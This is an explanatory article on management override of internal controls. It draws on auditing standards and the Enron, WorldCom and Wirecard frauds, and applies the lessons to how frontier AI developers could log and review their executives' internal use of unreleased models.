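# Management override of controls and the auditing of AI executives' own use of frontier models

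## What management override is and why it matters at AI developers

Management override happens when a senior manager bypasses or disables a control that otherwise appears to work. The term comes from accounting, where it usually concerns false entries in a company's books, and auditing standards require specific procedures against it in every audit. But the power to override controls exists wherever one person supervises the people who run the checks. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, that power may extend to who can use the models, which safeguards apply, and what record of the use remains.

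### Internal control and a payment that needs two people

Companies and auditors in the United States rely on a framework published by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. It defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel", which gives reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance with the law. In practice, internal control is the set of rules, checks and systems that keep a company's records and conduct in order. Its quality depends on the people who carry it out, and COSO says it can provide reasonable but not absolute assurance.

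One of the oldest such checks is segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. Suppose a purchasing clerk requests payment of a $40,000 invoice, and an accountant compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note before approving it. If the clerk invents a supplier and submits a false invoice, the accountant will find no delivery note. The accountant can't steal alone either, because she has no way to start a payment. Each would need the other's help, and asking for it is risky because the other may report the request. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies the same idea to federal agencies in the 2025 edition of its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which tells managers to consider separating the authority to approve a transaction, the custody of the asset and the accounting for it.

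A chief financial officer who manages both the clerk and the accountant can get around their checks in several ways. She can order the accountant to approve an invoice that has no delivery note, explaining that it concerns a confidential acquisition. She can raise the limit below which a payment needs no second approval to $50,000 and have the clerk submit the invoice the next morning. She can move the accountant to another department and appoint someone more compliant. She can also ask employees for help. The fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, covers this last possibility. That standard, *AS 2401*, says auditors must consider that managers may direct employees to commit fraud or solicit their help with it. Afterwards, the file will contain all the paperwork required under the rules then in force,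 so anyone who checks the payment against those rules will find nothing wrong.

### Missing controls, collusion and honest exceptions

COSO defines management override as "overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes", whether for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. A manager can therefore commit override without taking any money for herself. The motives COSO lists include inflating revenue to cover a loss of market share, reaching a bonus target, and hiding a breach of loan conditions or of the law.

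A missing control is a different problem from override. If the company had never required a second approval, the chief financial officer would have had nothing to override. The PCAOB lists absent controls, ineffective controls and management's ability to override controls as separate examples of an opportunity for fraud. Under its *AS 2110*, auditors treat a control as implemented only if it exists and the company uses it. A company can fix a missing control by introducing one, but it cannot fix override by adding another control of the same sort, because the manager who defeated the old one will usually have power over the new one too.

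Collusion among equals also defeats segregation of duties, as when a clerk and an accountant agree to invent a supplier and share the proceeds. Neither has authority over the other, so either can refuse without the risk to their job that comes with refusing a boss. COSO therefore lists collusion and override as separate limitations. In practice they often occur together, because a manager who cannot do everything alone has to recruit somebody. GAO notes that segregation of duties lowers the risk of override but cannot prevent it absolutely, since two or more employees may act together.

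Override is hardest to distinguish from a legitimate exception, which COSO calls "management intervention". Suppose the warehouse floods on a Sunday and the company needs a pump at once. The chief financial officer authorises the payment without an order or a second signature, writes down why, and tells the head of internal audit on Monday. COSO considers such interventions necessary because nobody can design a process for every condition. They are generally overt, and managers either follow a policy for them or disclose them to the appropriate people. Managers who override controls usually do not document or disclose what they did.

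The two acts may be identical at the keyboard. COSO separates them by purpose, which a reviewer cannot observe. She can observe whether the manager recorded the exception at the time and told someone who was free to object. This is an imperfect substitute, since a dishonest manager can write a plausible memo, and honest managers can forget to write one. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Management Override* (2026), a short guide for local governments, defines override more broadly than COSO does. It includes the official who has "too many important things to do" to follow the procedures. Such a person may have no bad motive, so this would not be override on COSO's wording, but the damage to the other controls is much the same. The broader definition seems more practical for executives' use of AI models, because a reviewer does not know the motive at the outset.

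### Why control frameworks call override an inherent limitation

COSO lists management override among the inherent limitations of internal control, the ways in which even an effective system can fail. Others include faulty judgment, human error and events outside the organisation's control. Override has a wider effect than a single mistake. COSO warns that if management can override controls, "the entire system may fail".

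Managers can override controls because they are in charge of building them. PCAOB makes management responsible for designing and implementing the controls that prevent, deter and detect fraud, so the person who can change a control also supervises the people who run it, and often decides their pay and promotion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that auditors in many other countries follow. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) states that auditors run a greater risk of missing fraud by managers than fraud by employees, partly because managers can override the controls meant to stop similar frauds by employees. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a pamphlet for the directors who oversee financial reporting, calls override "the Achilles' heel of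 fraud prevention" in its subtitle.

Although override is an inherent limitation of internal control, what a manager can override depends on her place in the hierarchy. The head of a division may be able to defeat every check inside that division but have no hold over a check that head office runs. A chief executive has authority over almost everything in the company, so the remaining checks are those held by the board, the outside auditor and the state. This is why IAASB expects those who oversee management to consider the potential for override, and why the Minnesota State Auditor wants the governing body to send the message that the rules apply to everyone. Moving a check up to the board means that the chief executive no longer supervises the person who performs it, though directors can be negligent or captive too. Despite the limitation, COSO still expects organisations to design their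 controls to prevent and detect override.

### Internal use of frontier models

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They normally use their models themselves before selling them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access and use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give almost the same definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research group Apollo Research, and add that a growing number of systems may only ever be used internally.

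The internal version of a model can differ a good deal from the public one. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they also impose filters and usage restrictions. Kwon and Casper report that staff inside the company often work with a "helpful-only" model, designed to comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more valuable for research and development. Internal systems may also have powers that no customer receives, such as access to proprietary code and the ability to launch new training runs.

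Usage logs and records of inference compute can both provide evidence of such use. A usage log records who used which model and when, along with the prompts, outputs, tools and computing power involved. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it, and a company may measure it separately to track cost and capacity. Each record can fill gaps in the other. If the company keeps no prompts, its compute figures may still show that one account used thousands of chips overnight, though not for what purpose. A single short question would barely affect the compute figures, so an auditor would need the log to see what the user had asked.

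Customers use a frontier model through an interface that meters and logs their activity. Kwon and Casper point out that internal users can sometimes bypass this interface to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), adjust the guidelines for the model's behaviour, or connect it to other tools. Internal use may still be logged, but outsiders cannot tell. According to Kwon and Casper, governments and the public have no reliable way to determine which systems a company uses internally, how it uses them, or whether it follows its own safety protocols. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in outsiders' knowledge of current practice.

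Kwon and Casper also raise the possibility that an employee with the right permissions could deliberately turn an internal system toward harmful goals, which they call an insider threat. A chief executive is also an insider, but one whom no manager supervises. Stix and colleagues come closer to this case when they warn that internal deployment could allow a company to accumulate power undetected. They recommend tiered rules on who may use which internal system, with an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise compliance. Whether these bodies could restrain a chief executive would depend on who appoints and dismisses their members. If the chief executive does, the members are in the same position as the accountant in the payment example.

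In one respect, a frontier model could make override easier than it is in accounting. The chief financial officer with the false invoice needed her subordinates' help, or at least their silence, and each of them was a possible witness. Segregation of duties works by creating that need. An executive who can give a helpful-only model work that once took several employees has fewer people to persuade, and fewer people can later testify. This is an inference from how the control works, not a finding about any company, and its strength depends on how much a model can do without human help.

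### Who can see the record

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer signs in to a helpful-only version of an unreleased model on a Saturday and runs several copies in parallel for six hours. Who can see the record of that session, and does that person report to the chief executive?

In a conventional hierarchy, the engineers who maintain the logging system, and perhaps a security team, would have access to the record. They report to a head of security or of engineering, who reports to the chief executive. The chief executive may also have the final say on how long the company keeps its logs, who may open them, and whether senior staff's accounts are exempt. An exemption can be justified, because executives deal with legal advice, acquisitions and dismissals that a junior engineer should not be reading about. But as with other management interventions, an exemption for the chief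 executive's account may be a sensible exception or the beginning of a concealment, and the software setting is the same in both cases.

Recording what the chief executive does with the model, reviewing the record, and acting on the findings are separate activities, and a company can do one well while neglecting the others.

The main concern in recording is completeness. GAO asks that records of transactions be complete, accurate and valid, and notes that managers can apply these objectives to any activity, including those that involve no money. A log with ten thousand employee sessions and none of the chief executive's would look complete to anyone who did not know to look for the missing ones. The omission is a missing control if the company never required executives' sessions to be logged, but it is override if the company had that rule and the chief executive switched the logging off.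 An outsider who sees only the gap cannot tell which occurred.

A reviewer must read the record, know what ordinary use looks like, and be secure enough to report anything unusual. For information technology, GAO recommends dividing responsibilities so that no individual controls all the critical stages of a process or can override an automated one. By that standard, the chief executive in the Saturday session should neither administer the log nor choose who reads it. A company can promise to log all internal use without settling who will administer the log or choose its readers.

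GAO says the effectiveness of a detective control, one that uncovers a problem after the event, depends on how promptly somebody corrects the problem. GAO would rather have managers prevent problems than detect them, and a developer could require a second person's consent before anyone opens a helpful-only model. That check is strong against ordinary employees but weaker against the chief executive, because the second person is a subordinate. Where managers cannot put the preventive control they want in place, GAO tells them to make their detective controls stronger and faster. Speed probably matters more here than in accounting, because a company can restate its accounts a year later but cannot retrieve data or code that left the company during a six-hour session.

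Speed also doesn't help unless the finding reaches someone with authority over the chief executive. An analyst who discovers the Saturday session on Monday morning needs to tell someone who can suspend the account, demand an explanation and, as a last resort, remove the chief executive. In most companies only the board of directors can do that. If the analyst can reach the board only through the chief executive's office, the chief executive decides what happens next, even if the log is complete and the review is competent.

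## How executives overrode controls at Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard

Enron's board of directors voted to allow the finance chief's conflict of interest. At the telephone company WorldCom, the finance chief gave orders to the people who kept the books. At Wirecard, a German payments company, prosecutors say that senior managers invented the business described in the accounts. All three companies collapsed even though they had boards, accounting departments and outside auditors.

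### Enron: the board's waiver

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred employees from owning or managing a partnership that did business with the company, unless the chairman and chief executive found that this would not harm Enron. In 1999 the board allowed Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, to run and invest in two such partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, which made more than 20 deals with Enron over the next two years. In each deal, Fastow had a duty to get good terms for Enron but stood to gain personally if the terms favored the partnership.

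The fullest account comes from a committee of Enron's board. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) drew on more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 65 people, though the committee could not compel anyone to talk and Fastow declined to answer most questions. Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so he took no part in the passages that judge the board.

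Management had argued to the directors that LJM1 would reduce the swings in reported profit caused by a large shareholding that Enron could not sell. LJM2, it said, would be an additional buyer for assets Enron wanted to sell, and could act quickly because Fastow already knew them. The directors discussed the conflict of interest at length and decided that extra controls could contain it.

In 1997 Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, became manager and part-owner of an earlier partnership, Chewco, which bought out Enron's partner in a joint venture. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had asked the chairman, Kenneth Lay, or the board for the approval that the code required. Fastow and Kopper both took part in the conference call at which directors considered the deal, but the minutes record no mention of Kopper's role. Kopper had invested $125,000, and he and a friend received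 more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco's stake in 2001.

Under COSO's definitions, Chewco was override from the start. The LJM partnerships began as something closer to an authorised exception, since Fastow disclosed the conflict to the people entitled to decide on it and they recorded their decision. The override came later, when he and others defeated the conditions attached to the permission. Those conditions grew more numerous with time, and Powers and colleagues checked what had become of them:

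| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, approve every LJM deal | Neither had a procedure for identifying all the deals, and some never reached them |
| Jeffrey Skilling, the president and later chief executive, also approves every deal | His signature is missing from many of the approval sheets |
| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron | In at least 13 deals with LJM2, Enron's negotiators reported to him directly or indirectly |
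| Staff complete an approval sheet for each deal | The form came with its boxes already ticked, and some deals closed before anyone had completed it |
| The audit committee reviews the year's deals | The reviews reportedly lasted ten to fifteen minutes, and the list for 1999 showed eight deals out of ten |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's earnings from LJM | It apparently did no such review before October 2001, when newspapers had begun to ask |

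Although there were many checks on paper, most of the people involved relied on somebody else's signature. Causey said he mainly made sure the relevant business unit had signed. Skilling said he would sign if Causey and Buy had. The committees relied on Causey's assurance that he had looked at the deals, and several directors believed that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also reviewing them. In at least those 13 deals, the people at the bottom of this chain reported to someone who was acting for the other party.

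Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, reported to Fastow, and in March 2000 he complained to Skilling about having to negotiate with him. His notes for the meeting include the line "I find myself negotiating with Andy" and a remark that resistance affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembers a conversation about McMahon's pay. Investigators found no evidence that Skilling acted on the complaint, and McMahon soon accepted a transfer that ended his contact with LJM. His successor, Ben Glisan, designed the first of the deals that did Enron the most damage. Glisan also had a share in Southampton Place, a partnership in which Fastow had offered interests to a few Enron employees. Two of those employees invested $5,800 each and received $1 million each about two months later.

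Fastow could make refusal expensive and cooperation very profitable, so segregation of duties gave Enron little protection against him.

The controls also addressed the wrong problem. Most were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price when it sold something to LJM, but in the deals Glisan designed, known as the Raptors, it is hard to say that anything changed hands. The Raptors were presented as hedges, in which an outside party agrees, for a fee, to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. But the entities that promised to cover Enron's losses were funded mainly with Enron's own shares, or with contracts for them. LJM2 contributed the outside money that was meant to let Enron treat these entities as independent. For that, the accounting rules required an outside owner who had control and had put at least 3 percent of the assets at risk. If Enron's investments and share price fell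 together, the entities would be unable to pay, and Enron would bear the loss it had told shareholders it was insured against.

In the second half of 2000 the Raptors contributed $532 million to Enron's reported pre-tax earnings of $650 million. Then both the investments and Enron's shares fell. By February 2001 two of the entities owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, and by March the shortfall was about $500 million. Causey and Buy received a daily report that showed it, but apparently neither told the directors. Just before the quarter ended, Enron transferred more than $800 million of contracts on its own stock to the entities and so avoided reporting the loss. Powers and colleagues estimate that the hedging deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

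How far the directors were deceived is disputed. Some information they needed was kept from them. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18 percent, but five months later he told LJM2's investors to expect 51 percent. But handwritten notes from the same May meeting suggest directors heard that the first Raptor did "not transfer economic risk" and so, in effect, that it was not a hedge. A list of risks shown to them began with "accounting scrutiny". Powers and Troubh describe the controls as a genuine effort and say the board can be blamed only for failing to probe the information it had, not for information it never received.

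The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) is harsher. The subcommittee had subpoena power and broader evidence than Powers and Troubh, including more than a million pages of documents and interviews with 13 past and present directors. It concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and ignored repeated signs of questionable practice. The two accounts agree that the board's most important decision, to approve the conflict of interest, was wrong. Powers and Troubh thought that the board should never have approved a conflict that needed so many controls, and the subcommittee recommended that boards prohibit such arrangements altogether.

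Several people besides McMahon had concerns about LJM. Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to discuss theirs and, according to later disclosures, decided to suggest that the board set up a special committee to examine whether the deals were fair. Two of the partners attended Enron's audit committee a week later, but there is no evidence that they raised the matter. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its audit fees, so a warning to the committee would have cast doubt on its own work. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes an Andersen managing partner, C.E. Andrews, dismissing the Powers investigation as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shield Enron's leaders and directors. Enron's board had indeed commissioned that investigation, but the subcommittee, which did not answer to Enron's directors, also criticised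 Andersen's lack of independence.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Lay about the Raptors and predicted "a wave of accounting scandals". Lay took the letter seriously. He and Enron's general counsel asked Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on LJM deals, to investigate, and the firm agreed not to question the accounting or examine individual deals in detail. Its lawyers spoke only to Watkins and very senior people at Enron and Andersen. They reported on 15 October that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge connected with LJM2 and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

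In November, Enron restated its accounts back to 1997 and disclosed that Fastow had made more than $30 million from the partnerships. Within a month it was bankrupt. A speaker at a US House hearing in February 2002 put the loss in market value at $70 billion. The partnerships hid losses from investors until the company could no longer survive disclosing them. But not all of the $70 billion can be attributed to them, since Enron had other troubled businesses and the Powers committee did not investigate the causes of the bankruptcy.

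### WorldCom: orders to the accounting staff

WorldCom's executives had the accounting department misclassify an ordinary expense, which required neither the board's permission nor an outside partnership.

The expense was "line costs", the price of carrying calls and data over telephone networks. According to Channel Futures' *SEC*, a trade press report on the later investigation, these made up about half of WorldCom's expenses and were rising. Under accounting rules, a company records such costs as expenses in the period when it uses the lines, so they reduce that period's profit in full. A company that buys something lasting for years, such as a cable, can instead record it as an asset and spread the cost over its life. The control was the usual one, in which accountants apply this distinction, internal auditors test their work, and an outside auditor, again Arthur Andersen, checks the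 result.

WorldCom's management first released reserves to boost earnings, according to an investigation report covered by The Register (2002). A reserve here is money a company has already charged against profit because it expects a bill. If the bill turns out smaller than expected, the company may properly release what is left over, which raises profit. WorldCom had expected to replenish its reserves by merging with a rival, Sprint, but regulators refused to allow the merger. Shortly after the reserves ran low, the company began recording a substantial part of its line costs as assets.

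A single journal entry, which is one recorded change to a company's accounts, is enough to do this. For example, an imaginary company has $1,000 million in revenue for the quarter, $600 million in line costs and $350 million in other expenses, so its profit before tax is $50 million. An accountant posts an entry that adds $200 million to the value of network assets and subtracts $200 million from line costs. Profit before tax rises to $250 million, but the company has no more cash than before. If it writes the new "asset" off over ten years, the charge is $5 million a quarter, which leaves a profit of $245 million. Unless the next quarter is better, the accountant must post another $200 million to keep profit close to that level, and the company then has two sets of write-offs. The false assets accumulate, so the fraud becomes harder to end the longer it continues.

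Channel Futures reports that a subordinate had already suggested capitalising the cost of WorldCom's excess network capacity in a July 2000 e-mail to two executives whom prosecutors later charged with fraud. The authority to do it lay with Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. Light Reading's *Reports*, another trade press account of the investigations, says that executives, most notably Sullivan, gave key employees personal gifts or loans, which discouraged them from acting against the executives' instructions. This closely resembles Southampton Place, though a loan may give the boss more hold over an employee than a windfall, because the employee still owes the money.

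The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment of Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, that he and Sullivan regularly met to review internal reports on the company's results. The general accounting department prepared them a monthly report on spending against budget, and tracked line costs each quarter through a preliminary income statement. If the allegation is right, the two men could see how far the real figures were from what they wanted before the public saw anything. The people who produced those figures were also in the chain of command, so their superiors could tell them to change the figures.

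WorldCom's internal audit team, led by Cynthia Cooper, uncovered the capitalised costs in 2002. A real asset has a purchase order, an invoice and something an auditor can inspect, while a relabelled expense has only the entry and the person who asked for it. A senior manager can order an accountant to post the entry without support but can't easily produce that support, so anyone who asks for it is close to discovering the fraud. The outside auditors could have asked for it too. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by a special committee of WorldCom's board, devotes a separate part of its findings to why they did not discover the fraud.

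WorldCom restated its results by $3.8 billion in June 2002 and by another $3.8 billion soon afterwards, The Register reported that November. The $7.6 billion total was interim, because investigators under Dick Thornburgh were still working and expected to find more improper adjustments. Beresford and colleagues later addressed both exaggerated revenues and understated line costs. At a US House hearing in July 2002, a speaker recalled that the shares had once traded at nearly $65 and warned that tens of thousands of people could lose their livelihoods and savings.

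WorldCom's method was cruder than Enron's. It recorded line costs, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks, as capital assets. Recognizing these as operating expenses didn't require understanding anything as complex as Enron's Raptor entities. The fraud depended on employees following instructions to make entries they knew were wrong.

### Wirecard: evidence from business partners

Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. A large part of its reported revenue came from what it called its third-party business, in which firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly handled card payments in Asian countries on its behalf.

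To check revenue of this kind, an auditor looks for evidence from outside the company. The partner firm can confirm how many payments it handled, and a bank or trustee can confirm how much money it holds. These confirmations are a strong control against the WorldCom method, because an accountant who posts a false entry at head office cannot make an outside party in Singapore confirm it, but they are much weaker if that party works for the fraudster.

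Prosecutors allege that Markus Braun, the chief executive, and accomplices inside and outside the company inflated the accounts for years with fictitious revenue and profits. They say the company was losing money and survived on bank loans. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business and is on trial with Braun, has confirmed most of the charges. He was central to building the network of shell companies through which Wirecard booked fictitious revenue, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a news agency report of 3 December 2026. With such a network, an auditor who writes to a partner for confirmation may receive a prompt and consistent reply from a conspirator. Every procedure inside the company can then work as designed, because the false information comes from outside.

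The money from Wirecard's third-party business was supposed to be in trustee accounts. KPMG carried out a special audit and could not establish that the third-party revenue was genuine. EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, had approved the company's financial statements for years before it refused to sign those for 2019. Wirecard had claimed that the trustee accounts held €1.9 billion, although Rhein-Zeitung gives the missing sum as €1.7 billion. The company collapsed in the summer of 2020 over whether the money existed. An auditor can establish that only by contacting the bank directly, without going through anyone the company has chosen.

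Braun denies the charges, and as of early December 2026 there was no verdict. He says that the third-party business was real, and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the board member for sales, who disappeared in 2020, diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no sign that the business existed and nothing to support the claim that anyone had diverted the money. The trial opened in December 2022. On its 298th day, the court said that prosecutors would make their closing speech the following week and that it hoped to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. Further delay remained possible. The third defendant, the company's former chief accountant, denies taking part.

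Prosecutors say that Braun, the chief executive, and his colleagues deceived the auditors. Braun says that one member of the management board deceived both him and the auditors. On either account, someone at the top of the company had enough control over its foreign partners to decide what outsiders learned about them, so the dispute over Braun's guilt matters less for understanding how the controls failed.

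Prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion, which would make Wirecard Germany's largest fraud since the war. The previous record was a little over €2 billion, at Flowtex, which leased out drilling machines, almost 3,000 of which did not exist. Wirecard's 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing, according to a November 2026 headline in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ex-Chef Braun sieht sich getäuscht*. If the court convicts the defendants, it may also confiscate what they earned from the scheme, almost €39 million in the case of Braun, the former chief executive.

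### How often chief executives and finance chiefs are involved

Three famous scandals are little evidence of how common this is. The later of two COSO-sponsored fraud studies covers 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both for some level of involvement in 89 percent of them.

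In the earlier period, 1987 to 1997, the SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 83 percent of cases. It named the chief executive in 72 percent and the finance chief in 43 percent, so it must have named both in roughly 32 percent. This suggests that in many cases the SEC saw one as acting without the other, who might have served as a check but did not do so in time. Boards were often in no position to help either. A quarter of the companies in the earlier study had no audit committee, and most of the committees that existed met about once a year.

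The 89 percent is the share of fraud cases that involve top executives, so it does not measure how many top executives commit fraud. The cases are allegations, and only those that the SEC chose to pursue. The figure is probably inflated because a regulator with limited staff has good reason to prefer cases against senior people, and a chief executive, who is responsible for the accounts, is easier to name than a bookkeeper. It also omits frauds by executives who were never caught, and they may well have been the best at overriding controls.

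The typical case was also far smaller than Enron. The companies in the later study had median assets and revenues of just under $100 million, and the median fraud was about $12 million. In a firm that size, the finance chief may know everyone in the accounting department, or post entries herself. According to IAS Plus' *Study of 347 accounting frauds in the United States* (2010), most of the frauds also took place before the effective date of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in response to Enron and WorldCom. The exact percentage therefore should not be applied to a large company today. Still, it seems safe to conclude that when regulators find that a company has falsified its accounts, they usually find someone at or near the top involved.

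### A waiver, an order and false outside evidence

The three companies differ most in where the evidence was. At Enron, much of it was in the boardroom. The directors had approved Fastow's conflict of interest themselves, and a committee might have stopped him if it had spent a day on the LJM deals instead of fifteen minutes, or had asked for his partnership tax return. Powers and colleagues see no reason why it could not have asked for the return. A waiver records who approved the conflict, but each later reviewer can treat that approval as proof that somebody has already thought about the risk.

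At WorldCom the evidence was in the ledger and the memories of the staff who had posted the entries. Reading board papers more carefully would have achieved little, because the entries had already changed the numbers in them. Finding the evidence took someone who could open the accounts, ask what supported a figure and report an unwelcome answer to someone other than Sullivan. Ordering staff to post such entries always creates at least one witness, and usually several. Whether they speak depends on what they owe the person who gave the order and on whether anyone outside the hierarchy asks them.

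Neither approach would have been enough at Wirecard, where the company's internal records agreed with the statements from outside it. More of the same evidence would have made an auditor more confident. An auditor would have exposed the deception by checking the underlying facts independently, for example by contacting a bank without the company's help. Wirecard's form of override is also the most laborious, because it requires accomplices abroad and a steady supply of plausible false documents, and an executive with real power over her own board and staff has less need of it.

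The categories overlap. Fastow had a waiver and still put pressure on subordinates and misled directors, while a Wirecard accountant had to enter the fictitious revenue in the books. But the categories need different reviewers. If a developer's board exempts its chief executive from the usage log, the minutes should show it, and a director can object. If the chief executive tells an engineer to delete a session, the engineer knows, and the log may have a gap. If she can have a harmless session that never took place added to the log, a reviewer who reads only the log will find nothing wrong. He would need a second record, perhaps of the computing power used, from a source she does not control.

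## What auditors must do about override in every audit

Auditors must look for management override in every audit, even if they have no reason to suspect anyone. For US listed companies, the rules are in AS 2401, which descends from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' 2002 standard, SAS 99. The international equivalent is the IAASB's revised ISA 240, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). Both require auditors to test journal entries, review accounting estimates for bias and examine the business reason for significant unusual transactions.

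### Why no company is exempt

Auditors normally do more work where they think a company's accounts are most likely to be wrong, but override is an exception. IAASB requires them to treat it in every company as a risk of material misstatement, meaning a misstatement that could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They must also carry out all three procedures "irrespective" of how serious they think the risk is. PCAOB likewise wants auditors to recognise that fraud is possible, regardless of their past experience with the company and their belief in its managers' honesty.

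Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in both management override and revenue, but the IAASB lets them rebut the presumption only for revenue, and only in limited circumstances. For example, they could rebut it for a landlord with one property and one tenant, where the rent is predictable and an outside firm handles the accounting.

The official reason is that override can happen in unpredictable ways. Override is also hard to rule out. Well-designed controls, years of clean audits and frank answers from managers suggest that a company is safe, but a company whose finance chief is quietly overriding controls can have all three. Even after dealing with her for ten years, an auditor mostly knows how she behaves in front of auditors.

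Auditors must presume a risk of override at every company, so at most companies the procedures will probably find no fraud year after year, and junior staff may come to treat them as paperwork. The IAASB accepts that the level of risk varies, and auditors must decide whether a company needs more than the three procedures. That decision is difficult at a small firm with one dominant owner. An owner who approves every payment makes it harder for employees to steal, but can also easily override the other controls. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* points out that many other PCAOB standards also deal with fraud, so an auditor's duties extend beyond the override procedures.

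### Testing journal entries

Managers who falsify accounts often do so by posting improper entries in the general ledger, the company's main record of its transactions, or by changing the draft accounts directly. Before choosing entries to test, the auditor needs to know who can post them, who approves them and how the system records them. The PCAOB also has auditors ask the people involved in financial reporting whether they have noticed anything inappropriate or unusual. Asking takes little effort, and staff may know about false entries, as the accounting staff at WorldCom did.

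The auditor then has to prove that her list of entries is complete, because the list comes from the company and a manager could leave out entries he wants to hide. Next she chooses criteria for suspicious entries, pulls the entries that match, and inspects the evidence behind them.

Imagine a manufacturer whose financial year ends on 31 December. Its finance department sends the auditor a file of 4,200 entries. For each account, she adds the year's entries to the opening balance and compares the result with the closing balance. Most accounts agree, but machinery comes out $400,000 too low and a few others are also wrong. The entries have serial numbers that run to 4,206, and six are missing. They were left out because the file covers only January to December, and the accounting system keeps anything posted after the books close in a separate thirteenth period. The auditor reruns the export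 herself and gets all 4,206.

She needs both checks because if someone had removed an entry and its later reversal, the balances would still agree but the numbering would have two gaps. A change to the draft accounts would have no serial number, so she also compares the draft with the ledger's closing balances, and they match.

For her criteria she draws on the characteristics of fraudulent entries that PCAOB lists, which include seldom-used accounts, unusual users, late entries with little explanation, and round numbers. She sets four filters:

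| Filter | Entries it selects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Senior users | Posted by the finance chief or anyone else who rarely posts entries | 31 |
| Late postings | Posted after 31 December for the year just ended | 118 |
| Round sums | Exact multiples of $10,000 | 164 |
| Rare account pairs | A combination of accounts that occurs fewer than three times in the year | 57 |

That makes 370 matches across 312 different entries, about 7 percent of the ledger. Of these entries, 265 match one filter, 38 match two, seven match three and two match all four. The entries that match only one filter include 120 automatic rent and loan payments in round sums, ten a month. The auditor checks those against the contracts, writes down why she is excluding them from further testing, and pulls the remaining 192 entries.

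The auditor asks for supporting documents for each of the 192 entries. The finance chief posted the two that match all four filters. One records a $250,000 cost for settling a lawsuit. The company has a signed agreement and a letter from its lawyers, and the finance chief explains that she posted the entry herself because the settlement was confidential. The other, from 9 January, moves $400,000 from repairs to machinery and is described only as "reclass". The invoices are for routine servicing, and nobody can show the auditor a new machine.

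This entry used WorldCom's method on a small scale and raised the year's profit by $400,000. It was also one of the six missing from the first file, so the auditor's filters could not have found it if she had skipped the completeness test.

A more careful finance chief could have evaded the filters. Suppose she had told a junior accountant in October to move the same $400,000 in eight uneven amounts of around $50,000. The user, the date and the amounts would look ordinary, and the account pair would no longer be rare because it would occur eight times. If the auditor also drew 40 entries at random from the 3,894 that no filter had caught, the chance of picking at least one of the eight would be about 8 percent.

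The IAASB requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in their work because people who know the usual tests can more easily evade them. An auditor might lower her thresholds, arrive at a site unannounced, or use software to search the entire ledger for anomalies. Both standards also have auditors consider testing entries from the whole year, but emphasize the end of the period, when fraudulent entries are most common. In this example, talking to the junior accountant might offer the best chance of discovery.

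Automation does not remove the risk of override. The IAASB warns that a manager may change the amounts a system posts automatically, and that the change may leave little or no visible evidence. Filters that select only manual entries would miss such changes.

### What PCAOB inspectors keep finding

PCAOB also inspects audit firms. In PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), its staff write that they continue to find a large number of deficiencies in the testing of journal entries. They describe five as common among firms that audit smaller public companies:

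- The auditor did not understand how the company prepares its accounts and controls its entries.
- The auditor did not select entries in a way that addressed the possibility of fraud.
- The auditor did not test whether the list of entries was complete.
- The auditor set criteria for suspicious entries, then tested none of the matches, or only some of them without a good reason for leaving out the rest.
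- The auditor could not show a good reason for the criteria, including how they took account of manual and automated entries.

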